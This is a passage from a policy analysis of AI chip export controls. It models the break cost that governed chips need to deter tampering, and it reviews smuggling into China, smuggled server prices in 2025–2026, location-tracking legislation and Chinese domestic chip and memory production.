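|---|---|---|---|---|---|
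| New | $50,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 1 year | $40,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 | $40,000 | $31,400 |
| 2 years | $30,000 | $12,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $25,400 |
| 3 years | $20,000 | $6,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $21,200 |
| 4 years | $10,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $18,300 |

If the price of second-hand governed chips stays fixed, the chip on the flat path is worth breaking only in its first year, and the chip on the rising path only in its first three. If the price falls, the flat-path chip is worth breaking for three years and the rising-path chip for its whole life. These periods are longer because the attacker pays less for the chip, even though its protection is as strong as before.

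This matters most where prices in the open and restricted markets diverge. Licensed users elsewhere may sell their old governed chips cheaply because they can buy better ones, while attackers who can't buy better ones still value the compute highly. Stricter border enforcement would have the opposite effect, because it would raise the price of all smuggled chips, including governed ones. If smuggling added $15,000 to the price of the governed chip, the break cost in the example would rise to about $61,400. That helps only against attackers who don't yet have the chips.

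The break cost can also fall because the attack gets easier. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the longer chips are in service, the more time attackers have to find ways around their security. Once an attacker has paid to develop a method, that cost is sunk, and the break cost for the next chip includes only the price of the chip, the work and the losses. In the example, this reduces the break cost from $40,000 to about $32,900. A second attacker who gets the method for free also pays about $32,900 per chip, even for a handful of chips, so if the method is published or stolen, the chips lose most of their protection against small attackers.

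### When the path turns out differently

A chip can also become worth breaking because the forecast was wrong. Suppose the designer expected the falling path and judged a break cost of $40,000 to be more than enough for a replacement value of $30,000. After one year, something cuts off the cheap supply, and the net cost of alternative compute jumps to $20,000 for each of the four remaining years. The chip's replacement value is now $80,000, twice the break cost, instead of the $20,000 the designer expected at that age.

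Older chips become worth breaking only after a larger rise in the cost of alternatives. With a break cost of $40,000, a new chip is worth breaking if the net cost of alternatives averages more than $8,000 a year over its five-year life. The threshold rises to $10,000 after one year, about $13,300 after two, $20,000 after three and $40,000 after four. A sudden rise in the cost of alternatives therefore puts the newest chips at the greatest risk, and the oldest may remain safe. These thresholds assume that the break cost hasn't fallen in the meantime.

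Regulators can also use the thresholds for monitoring. A regulator can tell that a fleet of one-year-old chips is nearing the point where breaking them is worth the cost without knowing the whole path of alternative compute costs. It needs the current yearly cost of alternative compute, a view on whether that cost will last, and an estimate of the break cost. The break cost is probably the hardest to estimate, because attackers have no reason to publish what they spend.

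### Chips sold later

Because every new chip starts with a full service life, the newest chips have the highest replacement value on any given date. Without discounting, and as long as the break cost doesn't change, the requirement for the whole design is simple:

required break cost = the highest replacement value that a new chip has on any date while the design is on sale

On the falling path, the first chips sold set the requirement, at $30,000. On the flat path, every chip is worth $50,000. On the rising path, if costs stay at $20,000 after the fifth year, chips sold at launch are worth $80,000 and chips sold a year later $90,000. Chips sold two years or more after launch are worth $100,000, because they have five years of expensive alternatives ahead of them.

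So a designer who tested only the launch date on the rising path would aim for a break cost of $80,000, which is $20,000 too low. A break cost of $85,000 would also be too low. No chip sold at launch would ever be worth breaking on this path, but chips of the same design sold two years later would be worth breaking as soon as they left the factory.

A manufacturer could respond by ending sales earlier or strengthening later batches. Burga's draft export rule would let the US government revoke a chip model's security certification if its protections no longer met the requirements, which would tighten the limits on further exports of that model. This power is intended for chips with weak security, but it could also be useful when a chip's security is unchanged and the alternatives have become more expensive. Revocation would not help with chips already sold.

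### What it takes to raise the break cost

The formula can also be rearranged to show how much stronger a design must be. The table starts from the example's 10,000 chips and a break cost of $40,000, and each column changes only one quantity.

| Required break cost | Work per chip (now $3,000) | Or share surviving (now 70%) | Or one-off cost (now $50 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $10,000 | 56% | $120 million |
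| $80,000 | $31,000 | 35% | $330 million |
| $100,000 | $45,000 | 28% | $470 million |

All three designs have a break cost of $100,000 against an attacker who works on 10,000 chips, but they differ against one who works on 100,000. The break cost is then about $93,600 for the design that makes work on each chip expensive and about $83,900 for the design that ruins most chips. It falls to about $39,600 for the design that relies on an expensive one-off discovery, because the attacker spreads the $470 million cost of that discovery over ten times as many chips.

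This arithmetic is why Petrie gives priority to attacks that are cheap to repeat. Under Burga's draft rule, a chip would qualify for looser export limits only if its protections were costly to circumvent, for example because removing them takes significant time or money in proportion to the number of chips. A condition on the total cost of an attack would be weaker, since a large attacker could pay that cost once and then free as many chips as it liked.

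Ruining chips works well only when the attacker has something to lose. CNAS argues that an enclosure needn't be tamper-proof to deter, as long as tampering is expensive enough or risks destroying the chip. Cutting the survival rate from 70% to 35% doubles the break cost, from $40,000 to $80,000 for an attacker who pays $20,000 per chip, and from about $11,400 to about $22,900 for an owner whose chip has no licence and no resale value. The owner's break cost starts so low that the chip is still worth breaking on the falling path. Only expensive work on each chip, or a one-off cost spread over few chips, adds much to the owner's break cost.

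The varied designs that O'Gara and colleagues suggest also raise the break cost. Suppose the manufacturer sells four variants in equal numbers, and breaking each one takes a separate method that costs $50 million to develop. An attacker with 10,000 chips then spreads the cost of each method over only 2,500 chips, and the break cost rises from $40,000 to about $61,400. For an attacker with 100,000 chips, it is only about $35,700, so variants help most against mid-sized attackers. If breaking one variant made the others easier to break, the gain would be smaller.

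Limits on how many chips each buyer can import also work by keeping N small. Under the January 2025 export rules that Burga discusses, companies in partly restricted countries could import up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a licence. An attacker limited to 1,700 of the example's governed chips would face a break cost of about $74,900. But companies are cheap to set up, and six of them could together import more than 10,000 chips a year, so the cap adds useful protection only if the regulator can tell when one attacker controls several buyers.

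### When the cheapest route runs out

The three paths assume unlimited supply. When the cheapest route can't supply all the compute the attacker wants, as with older chips in the first worked example, the attacker should compare the cost of tampering to that of the more expensive route that would supply the rest.

Suppose one route can supply 100,000 chips at a net $8,000 a year each, and another can supply any number at $15,000 a year each. Each of these chips provides as much compute as one governed chip. Over five years, the first route costs $40,000 per chip and the second $75,000. Suppose also that the designer has strengthened the example's chip so that freeing each one takes $22,000 of work. Each freed chip then costs $60,000 plus a share of the $50 million one-off cost.

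An attacker who wants 100,000 chips or fewer can buy them all for $40,000 each and has no reason to tamper. An attacker who wants 300,000 can get only the first 100,000 at that price. The other 200,000 would cost $75,000 each on the second route or about $60,300 each by tampering, so tampering saves almost $3 billion. A designer who compared the break cost only with the cheapest route would have concluded that the chip was safe by about $20,000 per chip.

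The average cost of the alternatives is misleading. Buying all 300,000 chips without tampering would cost about $63,300 each on average. If freeing a chip cost $70,000, which is more than that average, the attacker would still save $5,000 on every chip that would otherwise come from the second route at $75,000.

The one-off cost complicates this a little, because the attacker has to pay it even to free a few chips. With the strengthened chip, each freed chip saves $15,000 before the one-off cost, so the attack pays for itself only if the attacker is at least 3,333 chips short. The safest method is to compare the total cost of each plan, including plans that mix routes. In the first example, where the one-off cost was $200 million, freeing all 10,000 chips was cheaper than buying some and freeing the rest, so comparing averages gave the right answer.

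A market price can already reflect the capacity limit. If the cheap route sells to the highest bidder and buyers want more than it can supply, its price will rise towards $15,000 a year, whatever it costs to run. An analyst can then compare the observed price directly with the cost of tampering. If a government instead allocates domestic chips to favoured companies at $8,000 a year, those companies have no reason to tamper, but companies outside the scheme have to pay $15,000. The companies outside are the likely attackers, and the designer can learn very little about them from the official price.

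If the second route is also limited, buyers who can't get chips through either route must tamper or go without. The replacement value is then whatever the compute is worth to them. A company that would pay a net $40,000 a year for the compute would value a freed chip at $200,000 over five years, more than three times the cost of freeing one.

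## How do export rules and enforcement change the cost of imported compute?

Three of the alternative routes open to a buyer in China depend directly on what governments allow. The buyer can buy foreign chips under an export licence, rent chips in another country, or buy smuggled ones. (An export licence is permission to ship a chip and is separate from the operating licence that a governed chip renews.) The US and Chinese governments have opened and closed these routes several times since 2022, often within months. In the year to November 2026, the asking price of a smuggled server in China rose about fivefold.

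### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or around 220,000 H100-equivalents, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when Commerce began requiring a licence to export it.

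That requirement lasted about three months. Fortune (2025) reports that the Trump administration reversed course in July as part of a trade truce with China. Beijing then restricted H20 imports itself. The administration also abandoned the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which included the 1,700-chip allowance described earlier. Officials announced in May 2025 that they wouldn't enforce the rule, and they formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

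In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is about as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions set by a January 2026 rule. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number that went to American customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and chips entering the US on their way to China faced a 25% tariff. Washington approved ten buyers. The Insider's *WP*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post report, puts the number of Nvidia chips approved for Chinese companies early in 2026 at nearly 580,000.

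Few H200s arrived, because Chinese customs officials blocked them on instructions from Beijing. Months after Trump's decision, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had not sold any to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (2026). Several large internet companies later obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November 2026.

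In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China, about 2% of its revenue. It didn't disclose what share of these sales came from the H200. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia stopped shipping these chips to China in November without giving a reason.

For most of 2026, then, US permission did not limit the supply of licensed chips. Imported compute got much more expensive after January, although an analyst who followed only US policy would have expected it to get cheaper. This could reverse quickly because Beijing could release the chips stocked in Hong Kong with a single decision, unless Nvidia's halt also covers chips already there. That stock amounts to nearly as much compute as Epoch thinks smugglers brought into China through the end of 2025.

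### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies may still rent advanced chips abroad, but only in small quantities unless the supplier has a licence. The October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly mention rented compute, and data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbours grew by renting chips to Chinese customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that writes the export rules, now says such rentals were always illegal. Its new rule, issued in November 2026, requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a regulatory measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites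 an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s, far too few for a frontier training run but enough to run models for many users. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule adds up capacity within one data centre or across linked ones, so a company might rent just under the limit in several unconnected places. Closing this route would require counting everything a customer rents across all suppliers and refusing licences above the limit. Nvidia has also set its overseas cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese customers, according to Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026).

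### How much compute smugglers moved through 2025

Epoch estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median estimate would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. Epoch estimates that about 159,000 of the smuggled H100-equivalents arrived in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025.

Epoch reached the total in two ways. One starts with diversion, the point at which chips leave the legal supply chain. Epoch collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or went to smugglers. It then lowered the figure for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, and raised it for undetected smuggling.

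Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. US prosecutors accuse people at Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, about 141,000 H100-equivalents, though they specifically claim in the indictment that only $510 million of them reached China. In the other case, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment holding only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the missing 50,000 were all in a warehouse in Malaysia, the alleged total would fall by more than a third.

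The detection rate matters even more. Epoch assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of the diverted compute, with a median of 25%. (A footnote in the same study gives 10% to 60%.) It used the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about a third) as reference points. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents actually reached China, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%. Nobody has direct evidence of the rate for chips.

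Epoch's other method multiplies the number of dealers inside China by the chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer. Reporters counted more than 70 distributors in one 2024 investigation but spoke to only 25, and counted nearly 100 shops in another but spoke to only 11. Epoch therefore allowed for 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year.

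The diversion method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents (180,000 to 1.6 million) and the dealer method about 700,000 (230,000 to 2.3 million). Epoch averaged the simulated results of the two, giving more weight to diversion, and notes that the averaging itself narrows the interval. Several cases appear in the evidence for both methods, so their agreement is less reassuring than if they were fully independent. Still, an estimate by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, was 452,000 H100-equivalents, well inside Epoch's range.

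The route could supply a large buyer, since even the bottom of Epoch's range is many times the 10,000 chips in the earlier examples. Epoch suggests that resale prices may be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. Two of its cases fall just outside that range. One dealer sold $50 million of hardware for $103 million, and another sold $180 million of hardware for $230 million.

### The H20 ban of April to July 2025

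The H20 licence requirement is the closest thing to an experiment on how smuggling responds to a rule, because it began and ended on known dates. For about three months, Chinese buyers lost legal access to a popular chip that they had been importing. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025) summarises a Financial Times investigation that found at least $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips over that period. Epoch converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. One dealer, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of the total.

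The Financial Times also collected prices for an eight-chip server with Nvidia's B200, a newer and much faster chip that the US had never allowed into China. The server cost more than 4 million yuan in mid-May, when large quantities first arrived. By July it cost 3 to 3.5 million, about 50% more than in the US. The price fell by roughly an eighth to a quarter while the ban was still in force, which suggests that smugglers could find more supply within weeks.

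The episode is weak evidence of how the rules affected prices, though, because the B200 was new to the market, and new products often start expensive and get cheaper whatever the rules. Nobody published a comparable price from before April. The billion dollars also doesn't clearly show an increase in smuggling. Epoch's model implies that smugglers moved roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2024, before the ban, which is more than the 44,000 the Financial Times documented during the ban, though that figure is a minimum. Epoch does estimate much more smuggling in 2025 than in 2024, but part of the rise comes from its assumption of a higher ceiling on each dealer's sales during the ban.

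Dealers had also prepared for the ban, with Gate of the Era's founders setting it up two months earlier amid speculation that a ban was coming. The period afterwards doesn't offer a clean comparison either. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when Washington lifted the requirement, but Beijing then restricted the H20, and Epoch couldn't tell whether smuggling picked up again. The episode is decent evidence that smuggling networks could meet a sudden demand in 2025 at a moderate premium, but it doesn't show how much of that demand the ban created.

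### What a smuggled server cost in 2026

The best price series, drawn from several press reports, is for servers with eight B300 chips, which Nvidia and its partners began shipping in September 2025. The Insider and Downing give prices for September and early November. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, relays the Washington Post's price quotes from Shenzhen in late November. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report in The Standard, gives prices for late 2025 and April 2026, and Tom's Hardware gives one for June.

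| Date of the price | Price in China | In dollars | Multiple of the US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 million yuan | $570,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | about 7 million yuan | $1 million | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan | $1.1 million | 2.1 |
| Late September 2026 | about 13 million yuan | $2 million | 3.6 |
| Early November 2026 | about 19 million yuan | $2.8 million | 5.1 |
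| Late November 2026 | 20 to 23 million yuan | $3 to $3.4 million | 5.5 to 6.2 |

The last column uses Reuters' US prices of $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 in 2026. Tom's Hardware gives a US price of nearly $400,000, which would raise June's multiple to almost 3.

These are mostly asking prices, and buyers may pay less. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a rare record of an actual purchase, in which a university bought two H200 cards in October for 437,350 yuan each. Eight cards at that price would cost about 3.5 million yuan, while a trader was asking more than 6 million for an eight-chip H200 server at about the same time. The server's other parts are expensive, but they probably don't account for the whole difference.

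In April, tenants paid up to 190,000 yuan a month for a B300 server on a one-year contract. At that rent, and before running costs, a buyer would recover a price of 7 million yuan in just over three years and a price of 20 million yuan in nearly nine. Unless rents have risen a great deal since April, some of the November quotes are more than the compute is worth to most buyers. One Shenzhen trader told the Washington Post that demand would become very low beyond a certain price.

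### Whether enforcement raised the price

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro over the alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme. Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations. B300 prices in China had been climbing since the start of the year, and four industry sources told Reuters that prices rose sharply once the grey market came under pressure. The US price rose only about 10% over the same months, so most of the increase was specific to China.

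But demand in China was also rising. The Standard cites a Morgan Stanley note that Chinese AI models' share of worldwide usage rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March 2026. Three Chinese developers each reported that usage in February and March had risen by as much as six or seven times since December. Uncertainty over the H200 pushed some buyers towards the B300, and a worldwide memory shortage raised the price of every kind of AI hardware.

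Comparing H200 and B300 prices gives a rough way to separate the causes. An H200 server cost over 6 million yuan at the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier, even though Washington had legalised H200 sales in the meantime. The price of a B300 server rose about fivefold over a similar period. If stronger demand and Beijing's import limits explain the H200's threefold rise, something else must explain the rest of the B300's rise, and US enforcement is an obvious candidate. Buyers who couldn't get B300s would have bid up H200s instead, which would make enforcement look less important than it was. However, the B300 is also the better chip, so a boom in usage may have raised demand for it faster.

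The price of A100 servers also tripled, from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 in June 2026. Most of the A100s dealers were reselling had been in China for years, so seizing new shipments can't have directly made them scarcer. Buyers turned to these older chips because newer ones had become too expensive or too hard to find.

The number of smuggled chips reaching China would largely show whether enforcement or demand drove up prices in the spring. If enforcement did, fewer chips should have arrived in 2026 than in 2025, and if demand did, more should have. Epoch's estimate stops at the end of 2025, though Epoch notes that the recent disruption of several large operations may have reduced the flow. Most likely, enforcement and demand both raised prices, since the gap with the US price widened soon after the charges and the traders themselves blamed the crackdown. How much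 of the rise each caused is unknown.

The autumn price rise is harder to explain. Some traders credited tighter US controls for the latest increases, but one week before BIS released its rental rule, the B300's price had already reached about $2.8 million. The rule's release therefore can't have caused most of the rise, though traders may have anticipated the long-expected rule, and Nvidia's quota for its cloud partners was already reducing the supply of rented compute.

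### Location tracking and the bills in Congress

Nvidia discovered that Megaspeed's chips were missing by counting those at Megaspeed's sites. Tracking would make such counts routine. In the usual proposal, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

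The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows facility inspections or company attestations as well as signals from the chip, so the weakest version would require no technology. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's staff privately told him tracking was feasible. Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this.

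At the end of November, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of processors for government audits.

By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips at the level of the B200 and B300 for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to chips overseas. The other, the Match Act, covers chipmaking equipment, which matters mainly for domestic chips. Congress had yet to vote on the final defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay rewards to whistleblowers who report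 export violations, was not one of the three. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes another proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce explicit authority over offshore rental.

None of these measures has demonstrably raised smugglers' prices. The bills aren't law, and Nvidia announced its software requirement after the dates of the prices in the table. Dealers may have raised prices in expectation of the measures, but nobody has evidence of that.

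It is also unclear how much tracking would raise smugglers' costs. If a company's chips stop reporting, or report from the wrong place, the manufacturer can stop selling to that company. That would have hurt an importer like Megaspeed, which bought in volume for years. It would do less against a front company that buys one batch and disappears, and it would not bring back the chips. A smuggler may also be able to remove the software or keep the chips offline.

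The result would be different if the chip worked only after confirming its location. It would then be a governed chip, and the smuggler or customer would have to remove this restriction before using it.

### Whether smugglers simply adapt

There is a good case that enforcement only moves smuggling around. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so American and allied governments can act only against the part of the network outside China. In late November 2026, after a year of prosecutions, traders in Shenzhen were still openly offering B300s. One said he had been selling Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians for four or five years. Stan (2026) reported in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of B300s went up for sale after the rental rule. Some may be chips that overseas data centres could no longer rent to Chinese customers, and if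 those end up in China, the rule will have replaced rented compute with smuggled compute.

High prices also let smugglers spend more on evading enforcement. In late 2025, a B300 server sold for about $70,000 more in China than in the US, and a smuggler had to cover transport, bribes and risk out of that difference. A year later the difference was about $2.5 million, enough to set up many shell companies and lose several shipments for each one that gets through.

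The price is evidence against this argument. If smugglers could replace a lost route cheaply, competition between dealers should have pushed prices back down, as it seems to have done with the B200 in 2025. Instead, eight months after the Supermicro charges, prices had nearly tripled again. Anyone with enough money can still buy a banned server, but smugglers haven't restored the cheap supply of 2025. The protection a governed chip needs depends mostly on the price of smuggled chips, so it had to be much stronger in 2026 even though those chips never disappeared from the market. The need for stronger protection might not last. Networks that took two months to respond in 2025 might need two years this time, and a chip on sale from 2028 would still be in service when they responded.

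### What the price changes do to the required break cost

Suppose a licensed Chinese buyer can get a governed chip as fast as a B300 for about $69,000, one-eighth of the US server price, and that the alternatives last as long and cost as much to run. In late 2025 a smuggled B300 cost about $71,000. The buyer would have gained from removing the controls only if doing so cost less than about $2,000 per chip, so almost any protection would have been enough to deter removal.

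In late November 2026 a smuggled B300 cost at least $375,000, but buying H200s had become cheaper. Epoch's conversions imply that a B200, a close relative of the B300, does the work of about two and a half H100s, so two and a half H200s would replace the governed chip. They would cost about $280,000 at the server price from the end of October, or about $164,000 at the price the university paid. To deter this buyer, removing the controls would have to cost between about $95,000 and $212,000 per chip, up from $2,000 a year earlier.

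The requirement could fall just as fast. If Beijing released the H200s in Hong Kong and an H200 server returned to its autumn 2025 price of about 2 million yuan, two and a half H200s would cost roughly $90,000. Removing the controls would then need to cost only a little over $20,000 per chip.

These figures apply to a buyer who got the governed chip legally. Tighter enforcement also raises the break cost for someone who has to smuggle the governed chip in, but not for someone who already owns one.

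## How quickly are domestic fabs making the home-made route cheaper?

Domestic fabs didn't make the home-made route cheaper in 2026. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, nearly doubled its output that year, yet its prices rose. A Reuters report in Mint, *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), puts Huawei's Ascend 910C at more than 110,000 yuan in September, up from about 90,000 in January, and describes similar rises at smaller rivals. Whether domestic chips become cheap later depends mostly on memory, which has been harder for China to make than processors.

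### What goes into a domestic chip

A chip factory, or fab, prints many copies of a processor on a 300-millimetre silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes chips for Huawei and most of Huawei's Chinese competitors. Its output depends on how many wafers it can process each month and on its yield, the share of dies that work.

A working die also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. Most AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor. Packaging joins the processor dies and the memory into one device, and some devices fail at this step. Software then determines how much of the finished chip's speed a user gets.

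The scarcest input limits the number of chips. If Huawei has memory for 250,000 chips, extra wafers from SMIC don't help it make more.

### From yield to cost per working chip

Most of the figures here come from CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025). The processor die in the Ascend 910C measures about 666 square millimetres, so roughly 80 fit on a wafer. A source told CSIS that about 20% of them, or 16, work fully.

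Suppose a processed wafer costs $10,000, an invented figure. Each working die then costs $625, so the two dies in a 910C cost $1,250. The chip's 128 gigabytes of memory add $1,920 at $15 a gigabyte, which Epoch AI (2026) calls a very conservative price for smuggled memory. Suppose packaging costs another $400, bringing the total to $3,570. Industry sources told CSIS that only about 75% of 910Cs survive packaging, so each working chip costs $3,570 ÷ 0.75, or $4,760.

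The table repeats the calculation with a higher yield and with memory at three times the price. Mint's sources say HBM on the grey market in China typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay.

| Cost per working chip | 20% yield | 40% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Memory at $15 a gigabyte | $4,760 | $3,930 |
| Memory at $45 a gigabyte | $9,880 | $9,050 |

Doubling the yield gives twice as many working dies from the same wafers, but it cuts the cost of a chip by only 8% to 17%. Tripling the memory price more than doubles that cost. On these numbers, better yields would increase the supply of Chinese chips much more than they would reduce their production cost.

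Huawei has since switched to smaller dies, and Epoch thinks the likely reason is yield. The current generation, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. Defects fall at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. Yield is usually estimated as e^(−A × D), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A 20% yield on the 910C's die implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, about 38% of the smaller dies would work. A wafer holds roughly 140 of them, so about 54 would work, enough for 27 chips compared with 8 for the 910C. The real gain may be smaller, because SMIC makes the 950 on a newer process that may have more defects.

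### Whether SMIC has enough wafers

The available estimates of SMIC's yield on AI chips date from 2025 and vary widely. CSIS's sources put it at 20% and rejected a Financial Times report of about 40%. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), by IFP, a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, cites estimates of 5% to 20%, compared with 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (May 2026) still described SMIC as getting substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC.

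The capacity figures are hard to compare because analysts include different processes. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively estimated that SMIC's capacity for processes of 7 nanometres or better would be 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware gives 50,000 to 60,000 or more for 2026, but includes processes as old as 22 nanometres.

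Even the lower figures seem to be enough for Huawei. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. With 54 working dies per wafer and a quarter of the chips lost in packaging, that takes about 4,400 wafers a month, or about 10,000 if SMIC's yield is at the bottom of IFP's range. Patel and colleagues similarly forecast in 2025 that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of that year.

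But Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, told investors that a shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity would be the main constraint on domestic chips from 2026 to 2028, according to World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增* (2026). As a large customer, he knows how long he has to wait. SMIC has to split its capacity between Huawei's AI chips, other companies' AI chips and Huawei's phone processors, which yield better because they are small. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that competition for this capacity could prevent Cambricon, one of Huawei's main rivals, from tripling its output in 2026. SMIC could therefore have enough wafers for Huawei and still leave other designers short.

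Export controls on manufacturing equipment have slowed SMIC but not stopped it. China can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest features, so SMIC exposes each wafer several times on older machines. CSIS's sources say that by late 2024 SMIC had plenty of the older machines but was short of American etching, deposition and inspection tools. It then bought such tools from other Chinese companies, which had stockpiled them legally after saying they would make only less advanced chips. CSIS's sources expected these tools to raise SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity from 20,000 wafers a month to 50,000 by the end of 2025.

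### Why memory is the harder problem

China had no volume production of HBM as late as November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary memory, had sent several Chinese designers samples of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but the samples performed more like the previous type, HBM3. CXMT planned limited production by the end of the year. Its yields were only 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK hynix, the South Korean leader, so it needed nearly three times as many wafers for each working stack.

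Epoch is more optimistic about 2026. It estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, will supply enough HBM for about 240,000 Huawei chips that year. This is based on SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT would increase its HBM capacity from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware found no confirmed production on XMC's line, so the 240,000 looks like the least certain part of Epoch's total for the year.

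Huawei reduced its need for HBM by splitting the Ascend 950 into two versions. The 950DT has fast memory. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory its own form of HBM, but Epoch thinks it is closer to the cheaper kind found in phones and laptops. It moves data half as fast as the 910C's memory. This has little effect on how quickly a model reads a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but it greatly slows the model when it writes an answer. The 950PR therefore adds to China's compute on paper but suits only part of the work.

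### Who made how many chips

Epoch's median estimate for Huawei's 2026 output is 1.5 million chips, which provide as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. The Wall Street Journal's sources also gave 1.5 million. Epoch breaks the total down by the source of the memory:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, which Chinese companies could supply |
| 910C | 430,000 | Older imported HBM, including some smuggled in 2025 |
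| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Other Chinese companies together shipped about as many chips as Huawei in 2025, judging by the figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). Huawei shipped 812,000 and the others roughly 830,000, including 265,000 from Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, and about 116,000 each from Cambricon and Baidu's affiliate Kunlunxin. The investment bank Bernstein, which IFP cites, put the others' combined volume at only half of Huawei's. Unit counts also don't show how much compute each company supplied, because they count small and large chips equally. The research firm TrendForce expected shipments of high-end domestic chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026.

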